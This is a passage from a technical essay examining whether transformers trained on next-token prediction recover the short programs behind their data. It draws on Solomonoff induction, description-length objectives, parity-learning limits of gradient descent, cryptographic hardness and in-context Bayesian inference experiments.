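High epiplexity is therefore not evidence that a network has recovered the generating program, since the direct networks had more of it than the rule requires. Finzi and colleagues stress that it also does not guarantee success on new tasks, because it measures the amount of structure, not its relevance.

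Epiplexity captures something that the loss misses. Networks trained on chess games with the final board placed before the moves had a higher loss and a higher estimated epiplexity than networks that saw the moves first. After further training, both kinds did equally well on chess puzzles, but those that had seen the board first were much better at judging which side was ahead. A lower loss on one arrangement of the data didn't mean that the network had learned more about chess.

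### Which premises survive

Misra's first two premises, about what the loss measures and where it is lowest, hold for plain next-token prediction. But neither is evidence against transformers recovering the generating program, because that program's own probabilities give the lowest loss. In the cryptographic case, the obstacle is the time needed to calculate those probabilities.

The premise that many procedures reach the minimum survives as well, as the two addition rules show.

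The decomposition of the loss can't show whether gradient training favours the generating procedure over its rivals, because the rivals have the same loss. Misra's argument assumes that training doesn't favour it, but neither the example of π nor the contrast between the two measures gives a reason to think so.

Without that premise, his conclusion that models fail beyond their training data doesn't follow. Models with equal loss may fail or succeed there. After training on sums below 1,000, a network with a perfect score on them may give either 300 or 1,300 as the answer to 700 + 600.

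## Whether training favours short programs

A network trained on sums below 1,000 can reach zero loss with either a + b or (a + b) mod 1000, so which rule it learns depends on the learner's biases. The most useful bias would be a preference for short programs. Solomonoff induction is the ideal version of that preference, and some researchers think transformers approximate it. If they are right, training tends to find the program that generated the data, even though the loss has no term for program length.

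### Solomonoff's mixture of programs

Imagine feeding a universal computer random coin flips as its program. Solomonoff's prior, M(x), is the probability that the output starts with x. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, write it as

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over all programs p whose output starts with x. A 10-bit program contributes 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about a millionth. The prediction that symbol a comes next is M(xa)/M(x). Programs that disagree with the data drop out of the sum, and the others keep their relative weights.

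Suppose "mod 1000" adds 15 bits to the program for a + b. The shorter rule then has 2¹⁵ = 32,768 times the weight of the longer one, so the mixture gives 1300 much more probability than 300 as the answer to 700 + 600.

The mixture comes with a guarantee for any computable source μ. Let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program that turns random bits into samples from μ. The coin flips start with this program with probability 2^(−K(μ)), and when they do, the output follows μ. So for every x,

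M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x).

Taking logarithms, M needs at most K(μ) bits more than μ to encode any sequence, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is at most K(μ) at any length. This divergence is the sum of the expected divergences at each step. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, use the further fact that the squared difference between two predictions is at most ln 2 times their divergence. Adding up the steps gives

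Σₜ E[ Σₐ (M(a | x₁…xₜ₋₁) − μ(a | x₁…xₜ₋₁))² ] ≤ K(μ) ln 2.

The sum has infinitely many terms but is finite, so the expected errors must shrink towards zero. In this sense the mixture recovers any computable source in the limit.

Suppose the parameters and instructions for a linear congruential generator with a modulus of 2³² take 200 bits. The total squared error is then at most about 139, however long the sequence. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) notes that the average extra log loss per symbol also shrinks as the sequence grows. For 1,000 numbers written as 32,000 binary digits, it is at most 200/32,000, or about 0.006 bits per digit.

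If an N-bit program prints a fixed binary sequence, the mixture's total loss on it is at most N bits. Each wrong guess adds at least 1 bit to the loss, because the mixture gave the correct digit a probability of at most one half. So there can be at most N wrong guesses, but the bound doesn't limit when they occur. Some may come late, at the first digit where two programs' outputs differ. The bound also covers only predictions, so the mixture need not converge on one program. The mixture is uncomputable, so nobody can run it exactly.

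### Putting the programs in the training data

Grau-Moya and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tried to train networks to approximate this predictor. They ran random programs on universal machines and used the outputs as training sequences. When the programs' bits are chosen by coin flips, the outputs follow the distribution M exactly, so Solomonoff's predictor achieves the lowest possible loss on them.

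There are infinitely many programs, and some never stop, so Grau-Moya and colleagues capped program length, running time and output length. They prove that the resulting distribution approaches M as the caps rise. A network trained on it would approach Solomonoff induction if it could represent the right predictor and if training found that predictor. The researchers call these assumptions unrealistic and say that granting them makes the conclusion a tautology.

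Larger networks performed better in the experiments, and large transformers trained on universal-machine data transferred what they had learned to other tasks. The most precise comparison used simpler sources, in which the next symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones. An efficient algorithm computes the ideal mixture for these sources, and the largest transformer matched it on sequences of 256 symbols. This shows a transformer can learn to average over many possible generators. But the preference for short programs came from the training data, where short programs appear more often, and ordinary text doesn't come from random programs.

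Even a network very close to the ideal predictor may fail on a particular program. Li and Teng consider any predictor whose total expected loss exceeds the mixture's by at most η bits. In the worst case, its total squared error on a source μ is of the order of

K(μ) + η · 2^(K(μ)).

The second term comes from rare beginnings. Suppose a sequence starts in a way that has probability 2⁻²⁰ under the mixture. Replacing the next 10,485 predictions with coin flips would raise the average loss by at most 0.01 bits, because that beginning almost never occurs. But if the source always produces that beginning, the altered predictor performs at chance for all 10,485 symbols. A generator with 96 bits of parameters is far rarer under the universal prior, so a low average loss would guarantee almost nothing about how well the model predicts it.

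This is a worst case. Li and Teng prove that the extra error, averaged over sources in proportion to their prior weight, is only of order η. They also show that if a new mix of tasks makes no source more than C times as common as in training, the bound on the error grows only with log C + Cη. This is a reason to add training data for an important but rare kind of program.

### The case from ordinary next-token training

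*Transformers as Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (Young and Witbrock, 2024) and *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (Wan and Mei, 2025) make the claim for transformers in general. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) rejects it and describes Wan and Mei's construction in detail.

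Wan and Mei turn a trained language model into a set of programs. Each program contains the model, a compressed encoding of a string x and instructions for decoding it. These programs all print x, so together they contribute an amount M̄(x) to Solomonoff's sum M(x), and M̄(x) ≤ M(x). Reducing the model's loss on x shortens the encoding and raises M̄(x), so training improves a lower bound on M.

As Zenil and colleagues point out, a rising lower bound need not come close to the quantity it bounds. For example, a model that can't predict a generator with modulus 2³² needs about 32,000 bits to encode 1,000 of its numbers. The corresponding programs contribute about 2^(−32,000) to the sum, whereas a 200-bit program with a 32-bit starting value contributes about 2^(−232). Wan and Mei's later version assumes that M̄ is close to M on the data seen so far. For these numbers, that would require the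 model to have found something nearly as short as the generator's formula, and whether models do this is what is in dispute.

Another argument is based on treating the next-token loss as the length of a prequential code, which compresses a dataset while learning from it. A learner trains on the first example and uses what it learned to encode the second, then trains on both to encode the third, and so on. A learner that generalises after a few examples produces a short code.

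The rule x → ax + c mod 16 can generate a sequence of 17 numbers that runs through the full cycle and returns to its start. To encode this sequence, a learner that fills in a table and treats every unseen transition as a uniform draw needs 4 bits for each of the 16 transitions and 4 for the starting value, or 68 bits in all. A learner that averages over all 256 choices of a and c needs at most 8 bits to narrow down the rule and 4 for the starting value, or 12 bits.

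Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, observe that a transformer reading a prompt predicts each example from the earlier ones, so its summed loss equals the prequential code length. They conclude that training on many different tasks favours networks that infer simple models from their prompts.

But this code length again excludes the bits needed to describe the learner, and the learner that needs only 12 bits already has the form ax + c built in. Elmoznino and colleagues argue, plausibly, that training across many tasks keeps the learner from memorising one dataset. Their conclusion is about rules inferred from a prompt, and doesn't establish that the weights hold a short program. They also found that current methods can underfit and can fail on new kinds of task.

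### Simple functions and weight space

Networks might favour simple functions even without help from the data. Suppose every setting of a network's weights is equally likely. If fixing k bits of the weights makes the network compute a particular function, whatever the other bits are, then random weights compute that function with probability at least 2^(−k). A function that needs 120 fixed bits would be about a million times rarer than one that needs 100. Attempts to prove that networks favour short programs rely on this link between the volume of weight space a function occupies and its description length.

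In 2018, Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues drew random weights for small networks with seven binary inputs and found that functions with highly compressible outputs appeared far more often than others. Chris Mingard and colleagues later compared networks trained by gradient descent with randomly drawn networks that fit the same data, and found that a given function appeared with broadly similar probability in both groups. Most of this work used small classifiers rather than transformers.

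For these results to imply that training favours short programs, functions with shorter programs must need fewer bits in the weights. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) constructs transformers for which this holds. Some of the weights act as an interpreter, and others hold a program for it to run. Weights beyond the end of the program can take any value because they have no effect, so a shorter program leaves more of them free. The interpreter also takes up bits, the same number for every program. For a small problem, that number could easily exceed the 64 bits of a lookup table for 16 numbers, and the table would then occupy more of weight space than the formula.

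Whether a bias towards simplicity favours short programs also depends on how simplicity is measured. Standard compressors detect repeated pieces, and Zenil and colleagues object that compressing data this way reveals little about the shortest program that generates it. A few lines of code can produce the outputs of a large linear congruential generator, but those outputs contain few repetitions and so count as complex by this measure. A bias towards compressible functions could therefore lead a network away from the generating program.

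### Zenil and colleagues' two tests

Zenil and colleagues, like Fortnow, point out that the cross-entropy loss doesn't itself reward short programs. They concede that a network could still learn something like Solomonoff induction internally, so finding out whether training favours short programs requires studying trained networks.

Their first experiment used 48 short binary generators, divided equally among periodic rules, modular threshold rules, exclusive-or recurrences, and a family related to Walsh functions. Each method saw 16 bits and had to predict the next 64. The search methods received a list of 11,250 candidate generators and kept those that fit the 16 bits. The transformer had two layers of width 48 and trained for 450 steps on only the same 16 bits.

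| Method | Accuracy on the next 64 bits | Exact recovery | Loss per bit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Transformer | 0.544 | 0% | 6.89 |
| Frequency code using the last 8 bits | 0.571 | 12.5% | 1.00 |
| Context-tree weighting | 0.538 | 2.1% | 0.81 |
| All fitting candidates weighted equally | 0.748 | 16.7% | 0.70 |
| Candidates weighted by program length | 0.654 | 10.4% | 1.81 |
| Candidates weighted by the pyBDM estimate | 0.643 | 27.1% | 6.00 |
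| Candidates weighted by the pyCDM estimate | 0.717 | 37.5% | 3.19 |

The frequency code and context-tree weighting predict from statistics of earlier bits. The pyBDM and pyCDM methods use different estimates of a sequence's complexity. The transformer recovered none of the 48 generators, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from the frequency code's.

This was not a fair test of whether transformers can find short programs. The search methods were given a list of 11,250 candidates that included every target, and picking one takes only 13.5 bits. The transformer had no list and no other sequences to learn from, and its attention layers alone would normally contain more than 18,000 weights. Giving both symbols equal probability produces a loss of 1 bit per symbol, so a loss of 6.89 means that the transformer was often confident and wrong, which is expected after hundreds of training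 steps on 16 bits.

A better comparison would train the transformer on outputs from the whole class and then show it 16 bits of a new sequence. If the training generators were drawn equally often, the equal-weight mixture, whose accuracy was 0.748, would have the lowest possible loss. Training would push the transformer toward that mixture, but it is unknown whether it would get close.

The experiment doesn't favour Solomonoff's weighting either. Weighting all fitting candidates equally gave better accuracy than weighting them by program length. The frequency code, which contains no generator, also matched more continuations exactly than the length-weighted mixture did. Zenil and colleagues accept that their results support the value of having a list of candidates more than any particular way of weighting it. They also say that the transformer might do better if it were trained differently.

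More evidence made a large difference. In a separate experiment, a search started from eight bits and received the true value of one more bit, at a random position, in each of 14 rounds. It recovered 87.5% of the generators exactly, compared with 2.1% when it added its own predictions as evidence instead. Sixteen bits were often consistent with several generators, so a failure to choose the right one may be due more to the limited data than to the learner.

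The second test used 26 language-model checkpoints from five families, ranging from 0.8 billion to 35 billion parameters. Zenil and colleagues gave them sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2 and recorded the probability they assigned to each digit coming next. The reference class contained 177,591 deterministic programs, ranging from 3.58 bits for a constant sequence to 20.43 bits for rules that use the two previous digits.

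They compared the models with the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) code, which predicts digits from their frequencies so far. A mixture that gives this code a weight of 0.10 uses at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits more than the code on any sequence. After 24 digits of each model's worst sequence, the best model had used 4.5 bits more than the code, the median 36.5 and the worst 128.

The 3.32-bit figure depends on the chosen weight of 0.10. Solomonoff's mixture would instead weight the KT code by the length of its program. If that program took 20 bits, the mixture could trail the code by up to 20 bits and still be exact Solomonoff induction. Whether the gap keeps growing is therefore more informative than its size. On sequences of up to 256 digits, the gap settled at 7 to 13 bits for the three models closest to the reference, which is consistent with a mixture that gives the code a smaller weight. It kept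 growing for three others, which is evidence against a fixed bound for them, at least over that length.

Zenil and colleagues also tested whether the models' predictions could be any mixture of the 177,591 programs. They rejected this in 80 of 91 tests, and the other 11 were too noisy to decide. But Solomonoff's full mixture would fail the same test, because, like a language model, it has to allow for sequences outside this small class.

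Another measure was whether the models lost more bits on sequences with longer programs, as the reference mixture does. On a scale where 0 matches the mixture and 1 matches the KT code, Qwen3.5 scores fell from 1.42 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.08 at 27 billion, while Gemma 4 scores rose from 0.70 at 2 billion to 1.63 at 31 billion. Two other models scored between 0.06 and 0.20, with or without instruction or reasoning training.

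The low scores may not reflect a preference for short programs, because much of the pattern depended on how the experimenters presented the digits. Putting a space after each digit moved one Gemma model's score from 2.47 to −1.74. The models also assigned as much as 83% of their probability to tokens other than the three digits, and the analysis discarded that share. Zenil and colleagues conclude that they can't establish an effect of model size in either direction.

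The tests are therefore evidence against the claim that every language model behaves like a Solomonoff predictor, but they do not establish how strongly a transformer prefers short programs when such programs generated its training data.

### Adding program length to the loss

If ordinary training doesn't reliably favour short programs, developers could add program length to the loss. This is the principle of minimum description length, which says that the best model is the one that gives the shortest total description of the model and the data together. In the version that Shaw and colleagues begin with, a sender transmits the model h and then uses it to encode the answers Y to inputs X that the receiver already has. The total length is

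−log₂ α(h) − log₂ p(Y | X; h),

where α is a probability distribution over models, fixed in advance. Ordinary training minimises only the second term.

The choice of α determines which models count as simple. Weight decay, for instance, amounts to choosing a bell curve centred on zero for each weight. It makes small weights cheap whatever they compute, and a short program may need large ones. Shaw and colleagues instead look for a choice under which the cheapest weights that compute a function f cost K(f) bits, up to a constant. The minimum is then, up to a constant,

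min over f of [ K(f) − log₂ p(Y | X; f) ],

and no other code of this two-part kind can do better by more than a constant, whatever the dataset.

A finite transformer can't run every program, so Shaw and colleagues consider a growing family of networks. They prove that the shortest description approaches the ideal one as the limits on time and memory rise. More layers allow longer running times, and more learned vectors in front of the input provide more room for the program. A compiler called ALTA translates a program into weights that make the network simulate a Turing machine. The proof covers transformer encoders, which read the whole input at once.

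This first objective depends on a mapping from specific programs to weights, so gradient descent can't readily use it. Shaw and colleagues also construct a differentiable objective with the same kind of guarantee. It penalizes weights less when they cluster around a few shared values or don't need to be precise. But the guarantee holds only in the limit, up to a constant, and at the minimum of the objective, which training still has to reach.

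To check whether it does, they used parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. They compared networks that started from random weights with one that started from weights they had built by hand.

| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits for the model | Bits for the training answers | Accuracy outside the training distribution |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random | Ordinary loss | — | 25 | 56.4% |
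| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 240 | 60.4% |
| Built by hand | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% |

All three networks answered every training example correctly, but only the hand-built one worked reliably on longer strings. The new objective favoured this network, whose description was more than 3,000 times shorter, but gradient descent from random weights didn't reach it. This is evidence for part of Misra's conclusion but not for his explanation, because the loss did reward a short program here.

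Shaw and colleagues found the same problem in a two-layer network that only had to copy its input. In the hand-built solution, the weights clustered tightly around several values, so they could be described briefly. When the network was trained from random weights, the distribution used to calculate the weights' description length collapsed to a single broad cluster. They suspect that this kept the optimiser from finding the shorter description.

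## Which short programs gradient descent can find

A network can fail to recover a short program because no setting of its weights computes the program, because such weights exist but training doesn't reach them, or because no efficient learner could work out the program from the examples. *Expressivity and Learnability of Sequence Models* (Bhattamishra, 2026) separates these obstacles in a similar way, and also distinguishes them from a lack of data. In Shaw and colleagues' parity experiment, the hand-built network worked, so suitable weights existed and training failed to find them.

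### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A transformer with 32 layers performs 32 rounds of attention and feed-forward computation, whether its input has ten tokens or ten thousand. A longer input increases the computation in each layer but not the number of sequential steps.

Theorists therefore compare a single pass to a circuit of fixed depth built from threshold gates, each of which outputs 1 when enough of its inputs are 1. Such a circuit can compute parity. One layer of gates tests whether there is at least one 1, at least two, at least three, and so on. Alternately adding and subtracting the results gives 1 for an odd count and 0 for an even count. For example, three 1s give 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and four give 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0. But these circuits probably can't track the order of five objects through an arbitrarily long series of shuffles, although nobody has proved this.

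With a chain of thought, the model can write down the order after each shuffle. Each token it writes starts a new pass that can read the earlier tokens, so a thousand shuffles become a thousand easy steps. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that transformers with a chain of thought can solve any polynomial-time problem if their numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length.

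Many of these proofs construct a different transformer for each maximum input length. Qiao and colleagues prove that one fixed transformer with finite precision and a chain of thought can't match a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer with unlimited memory, on inputs of every length. It can't even do arithmetic at every length. In 1 + 1 + 1 + …, each extra term changes the answer, but rounding eventually makes the position markers repeat and turns the smallest attention weights into zero, so the network can't distinguish all the lengths.

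With unlimited precision, the obstacle is dilution. Attention averages over the input, so changing one of n tokens (other than the last) moves the final output by at most

C (ln n)^(L−1) / n,

where L is the number of layers and C depends on the network. From this bound, Qiao and colleagues derive a claim about trained transformers: the probability that training produces one that is correct at every length is zero. The proof needs three assumptions:

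- The task has infinitely many inputs whose answer changes when only a few tokens change (at most a constant times n^α, with α below 1). Arithmetic qualifies, because changing one digit can change the result.
- Training spreads its final weights continuously, so that a set of weights with zero volume has zero probability.
- The number of acceptable chains of thought for an input of length n grows more slowly than roughly √(n^(1−α)).

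This theorem limits trained transformers less than it seems to. The proof uses no property of gradient descent and would apply equally to weights drawn at random from a bell curve. A network that adds perfectly up to a million digits and then fails counts as a failure, as would any physical computer with finite memory. Qiao and colleagues also define their transformer without layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) cites a construction that uses this step to compute parity, which a bound of this kind would otherwise rule out on long inputs. Qiao and colleagues leave open whether transformers with unlimited precision are Turing complete without any of their assumptions.

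They also prove that an agent can simulate any Turing machine by calling finite-precision transformers in a loop, with simple tools for reading and writing an external memory. In an experiment with 1,300 arithmetic expressions, agents of this type beat the same models answering in one response by 18 to 35 percentage points on expressions with 30 operators, though they did not always do better on short expressions. Thirty operators is a short input by the standards of the theorems, so mistakes that accumulate over many steps explain the errors in single responses better than a limit on what transformers can represent.

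### A one-line program with an uninformative gradient

Suppose someone secretly picks a subset of d bits and labels random strings by whether the chosen bits contain an odd number of 1s. If the subset is bits 1, 4 and 7, the whole program is (x₁ + x₄ + x₇) mod 2.

A learner can't find this subset by gradually improving a guess. If it guesses bits 1 and 4, its answers match the labels whenever bit 7 is 0, which is exactly half the time. That is no more often than a guess that shares no bits with the secret subset.

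Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, worked out what this means for gradient descent. Let the labels h(x) be +1 or −1, let p(x) be the network's output, and let the loss be ½(p − h)². The gradient over the whole distribution is then

E[p∇p] − E[h∇p].

The term E[p∇p] is the same for every secret subset, so all the information about the subset is in E[h∇p], the correlation between the labels and the network's derivatives. Any two different parities have zero correlation with each other. A fixed function therefore can't correlate strongly with many of them, and its squared correlations with all 2^d parities add up to at most its own average square. If the average squared size of ∇p is at most G², the variance of the gradient across the possible subsets is at most

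G² / 2^d.

With 20 bits there are 1,048,576 subsets, so the part of the gradient that depends on the subset has a typical size of at most G/1,024. Estimating the gradient from a batch of B examples adds noise of roughly G/√B. To bring the noise down to G/1,024, each step would need about a million examples, as many as there are 20-bit strings. With 100 bits, the part that depends on the subset shrinks to about G/10^15.

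The bound applies to any differentiable network at any fixed setting of its weights. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained a network with one hidden layer wide enough to represent every parity. Its accuracy after a fixed amount of training fell as they added bits, and at around 30 bits it did no better than chance within a reasonable training time.

The data are not to blame. If vᵢ is 1 for each bit in the secret subset and 0 for the others, every labelled string gives an equation

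x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + … + x₂₀v₂₀ = y (mod 2).

About 25 random examples are usually enough to solve for all 20 unknowns by Gaussian elimination, which adds equations together to cancel variables. The work grows only as d³ for d unknowns. Elimination succeeds because it combines individual examples, whereas a gradient over the whole distribution contains only averages. Theorists call a learner that receives only approximate averages a statistical-query learner, and they have long known that such learners can't find parities efficiently. Transformers don't seem to learn to apply elimination to examples in a prompt either. Bhattamishra trained them to infer Boolean functions from labelled examples in the prompt, and on parities they did little better than chance.

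The variance bound does not rule out every form of gradient descent. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that a suitable algorithm could reconstruct the parity from gradients on individual random inputs, because these gradients haven't been averaged. An earlier paper, *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018), conjectured that gradient descent could learn random parities in polynomial time from carefully chosen starting weights that contain no information about the secret subset. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) reports that later work confirmed that networks trained by stochastic gradient descent can do so. But developers start from random weights and average gradients over batches, and the bound is a good guide to that kind of training.

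### Small subsets and sensitive functions

Parity is much easier to learn when the secret subset is small. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained several kinds of network, including transformers, on strings of 10, 20 or 30 bits with two to four secret bits. For each combination, at least a fifth of the runs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps at some learning rate. The transformers were less robust and needed batches of at least 16 examples.

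The number of training steps grew roughly as n^(αk), where n is the number of bits, k is the number of secret bits and α is a small constant. The number of possible subsets grows in a similar way, from 27,405 subsets of four among 30 bits to about 17 trillion subsets of ten among 100 bits. About 15 well-mixed examples are enough to identify one subset among 27,405, so nearly all of the difficulty is computational. Barak and colleagues note that the growth in steps is close to the best that any statistical-query learner can achieve.

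Accuracy stayed near chance for most of training and then rose suddenly. Barak and colleagues found that the gradient was slightly larger for the relevant bits from the start and that training gradually amplified the difference. The results don't fit a blind search, which would sometimes succeed almost at once, because none of a million runs did. A flat loss curve is therefore weak evidence that a network is making no progress towards the program.

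If gradient descent simply favoured short programs, it should do especially well when every bit counts. The program for this full parity needs no list of positions, and there is no secret subset to find, so the variance bound doesn't apply. Yet transformers have persistent trouble learning it. Hahn and Rofin attribute this to its sensitivity, which is the average number of single-bit changes that would alter the output:

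| Function of n bits | Average sensitivity |
|---|---:|
| First bit | 1 |
| Majority | about √n |
| Full parity | n |

Attention averages over the input, so one bit among n has only a small influence on the result. To compute parity, the network has to magnify that influence, either with large weights or through layer normalisation. Hahn and Rofin prove that on long inputs, tiny random changes to the weights of such a network usually produce a much less sensitive function. Transformers that compute parity are therefore isolated points in weight space, and a randomly initialised network is very unlikely to start near one.

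Hahn and Rofin's experiments agree with their theory. For inputs of 4 to 30 bits, the solutions for parity became more fragile as the length increased, while those for majority and the first bit hardly changed. They also trained transformers on random functions, using 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible 10-bit inputs, and the networks learned functions that were less sensitive than the true ones. Random functions have no short programs, so this test can't distinguish a preference for low sensitivity from a preference for short programs. Parity over all the input bits can, because it has a short program but high sensitivity, and transformers find it hard to learn. The theory describes long inputs and the shape of the loss, not the path that training takes, and it covers only transformers that read the whole input at once. It may help explain why networks that learn parity on short strings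 often fail on longer ones.

### Supplying the intermediate steps

Full parity becomes easy if the network can keep a running answer, flipping it when the next bit is 1 and leaving it unchanged when the bit is 0. Each step depends on only two values, the previous answer and the current bit, so its sensitivity does not grow with the length of the string. Hahn and Rofin found little fragility with these steps written out, even at lengths of around 300.

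Kim and Suzuki prove that training on intermediate steps also solves the secret-subset problem. They arrange the k secret bits in a binary tree. With eight secret bits, the network predicts the parity of each of four pairs, then combines these into two results and then one. The loss scores all seven values. During training, the network receives the correct earlier values when it predicts the next one, a method called teacher forcing.

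For each value, the network now only has to find the two earlier values that produce it. With bits written as +1 and −1, multiplying the target by both values in the correct pair always gives +1, while for a wrong pair the product averages close to zero. A gradient can detect that difference. With 32 secret bits out of 64, the network makes 31 choices, each among a few thousand pairs, instead of one choice among 1.8 × 10¹⁸ subsets.

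Kim and Suzuki show that one gradient update is enough, given somewhat more than d² examples. They also prove that training on the final answer alone requires many more updates, though the proof assumes an adversary can choose small errors in the gradient. In their experiments with 64 bits, 32 of them secret, and 100,000 examples, a transformer trained only on the final answer never did better than chance, while one trained on the intermediate values with teacher forcing solved the problem. Without teacher forcing, early mistakes spoiled the later steps, but the network succeeded when a filter blocked those steps until the earlier ones gave useful results.

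The transformer in these proofs has a single layer built for the task. Its attention depends only on position, and its feed-forward layer already turns the average of two bits into their parity. The training data also reveal much of the program. For example, a column of values equal to the parity of bits 1 and 4 reveals that both bits are in the secret subset. The results therefore show that gradient descent can recover this program from a record of it running, which worked solutions and execution logs sometimes contain. They don't show that a transformer can recover it from its final outputs alone.

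### Programs that no efficient learner can recover

No practical learner can recover certain short programs if modern cryptography is secure. The cryptographic generators that Fortnow considers are one example. Pseudorandom functions are another, and they remain unlearnable even when the learner chooses its own inputs. A pseudorandom function is a fixed piece of code with a secret key of, say, 128 bits. Anyone with the key can compute it quickly, but without the key no efficient algorithm can distinguish it from a random function.

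Suppose an efficient learner could find any short, fast program from a moderate number of examples. After studying some outputs of a pseudorandom function, it could predict the output for a new input. No learner can do this for a truly random function, because the earlier outputs carry no information about the new one. Checking the learner's predictions would therefore distinguish pseudorandom functions from truly random ones, which by definition no efficient test can do. As with the generators, the obstacle is computing time, not a shortage of data. Trying all the keys at a trillion per second would take about 10¹⁹ years.

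Pseudorandom functions exist if and only if one-way functions do. A one-way function is easy to compute, but no efficient algorithm can invert it except with negligible probability. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020) connects the existence of one-way functions to the search for short programs. It uses a time-bounded version of Kolmogorov complexity, K^t(x), which is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t(n) steps, where n is the length of x. Unlike ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, K^t is computable, because a computer can try every program up to a certain length and stop each one at the time limit. But this search takes exponential time.

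Liu and Pass prove that one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is mildly hard on average. Mildly hard means that, for some polynomial p, every efficient randomised algorithm gets K^t wrong on at least a fraction 1/p(n) of n-bit strings once n is large enough. If p(n) = n², the algorithm would fail on at least one in a million strings of length 1,000. The result holds for any polynomial time limit at least slightly greater than the string's length, and also when the task is to output the shortest program itself.

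One direction of the proof starts from a function that takes a length ℓ and an ℓ-bit program, runs the program, and returns ℓ with the output. Inverting this function on ℓ and x means finding an ℓ-bit program that prints x. If no one-way functions existed, an efficient algorithm could usually invert it, and trying each length in turn would give K^t(x). In the other direction, a pseudorandom generator's outputs have short programs, consisting of the generator and the seed, while most random strings don't. An algorithm that computed K^t could therefore tell the generator's outputs from random strings. To handle algorithms that sometimes err, Liu and Pass use a generator whose outputs are spread widely enough that the algorithm can't err on nearly all of them.

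The theorem is about uniformly random strings, which are nearly all incompressible. The string's length, n, is therefore almost always close to the right answer, and the hard part is finding the exact value. *On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression* (2024) gives a related equivalence for structured data: one-way functions exist if and only if near-optimal compression is hard on average for some distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. This only requires one such distribution to be hard, so data from other short programs may still be easy to compress.

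Learning would be far easier if one-way functions did not exist. Under that assumption, Hirahara and Nanashima (2023) construct strong learning algorithms in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) describes their result as making arbitrary sequences from time-bounded processes learnable. That would be a feasible counterpart to Solomonoff induction, but the assumption, if true, would also break most of cryptography.

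### Failures of transformers and failures of everyone

We can test whether a failure is specific to gradient-trained transformers by checking whether another feasible method succeeds on the same data. Gaussian elimination can recover a secret parity on 64 bits, and a patient person could do it by hand. A transformer that fails on this task has a weakness that other learners don't share, and its failure supports Misra's view that training on outputs can fail to recover the program.

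Elimination stops working when the labels are slightly noisy, because adding equations together also adds up their errors. Barak and colleagues note that, even with very little noise, researchers believe every algorithm needs about n^k steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent, to find k secret bits. Gradient descent comes close to that on small problems, so it loses little by averaging instead of using elimination.

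No efficient algorithm can learn a pseudorandom function from its outputs, and neither can people if an efficient computer could simulate human reasoning. A transformer's failure to recover one is therefore not evidence of a gap between deep learning and human thought. By contrast, algebra can recover the constants of a linear congruential generator, and transformers learn to predict many of these generators. No theorem establishes whether a feasible learner can find the laws of physics from data, but people have already found many of them this way, so at least some must be learnable.

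## Inferring a rule from examples in the prompt

When there are too many possible rules to store, a network has to infer which ones fit the examples in the prompt. The predictor with the lowest loss averages over these rules, weighting each by its probability given the examples (its posterior).

Nobody can calculate the posterior for ordinary text, because nobody has a list of the possible rules. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) therefore built synthetic tasks, which they call Bayesian wind tunnels. Each task has an exact, known posterior and too many possible rules to memorise. At every position, the researchers can measure in bits how far the network's prediction is from the correct one.

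### Comparing a network with the exact posterior

In one of these tasks, each sequence uses a new one-to-one mapping of 20 symbols onto themselves, and the network is shown one input and its output at a time. No input repeats, so after k pairs the 20 − k unused outputs are equally likely, and the correct entropy for the next output is log₂(20 − k) bits. After 16 pairs, four outputs remain and the entropy is 2 bits. On 2,000 new mappings, out of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible ones, the entropy of a small transformer's predictions differed from the correct value by 0.003 bits on average. Two different distributions can have the same entropy, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared the predicted probabilities with the correct ones and found a divergence of about 0.001 bits.

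Another task used hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state moves at random among five possibilities and emits a symbol at each step. The prompt starts with the probabilities for each process, and the network has to update its estimate of the state after every symbol. The error was 0.000075 bits at 20 steps, the training length, and 0.029 bits at 50 steps. Agarwal and colleagues take the smooth growth of the error as strong evidence of a general updating procedure. The procedure isn't exact, since the error grew almost 400-fold, but the error stayed far below the 0.4 bits of a network that failed the task.

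That network was a plain feed-forward network of the same size that received all the earlier tokens at once. On the one-to-one mappings it was off by 1.85 bits. Its lack of attention doesn't explain these failures, because two recurrent networks without attention did much better. An LSTM, an older design, came within 0.009 bits on the mappings. Mamba, a newer one, succeeded on both tasks and beat the transformer on hidden states (0.024 bits against 0.049). Attention helped more clearly when the task was to look up one of 16 earlier pairs. The transformer was always right, Mamba was right 97.8% of the time, and the LSTM did no better than chance.

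An arbitrary mapping has no short rule to find. The ideal predictor only tracks which outputs have been used, so success on this task shows that a model can eliminate those outputs and assign well-calibrated probabilities to the rest, not that it has recovered a program.

### A rotation or an arbitrary mapping

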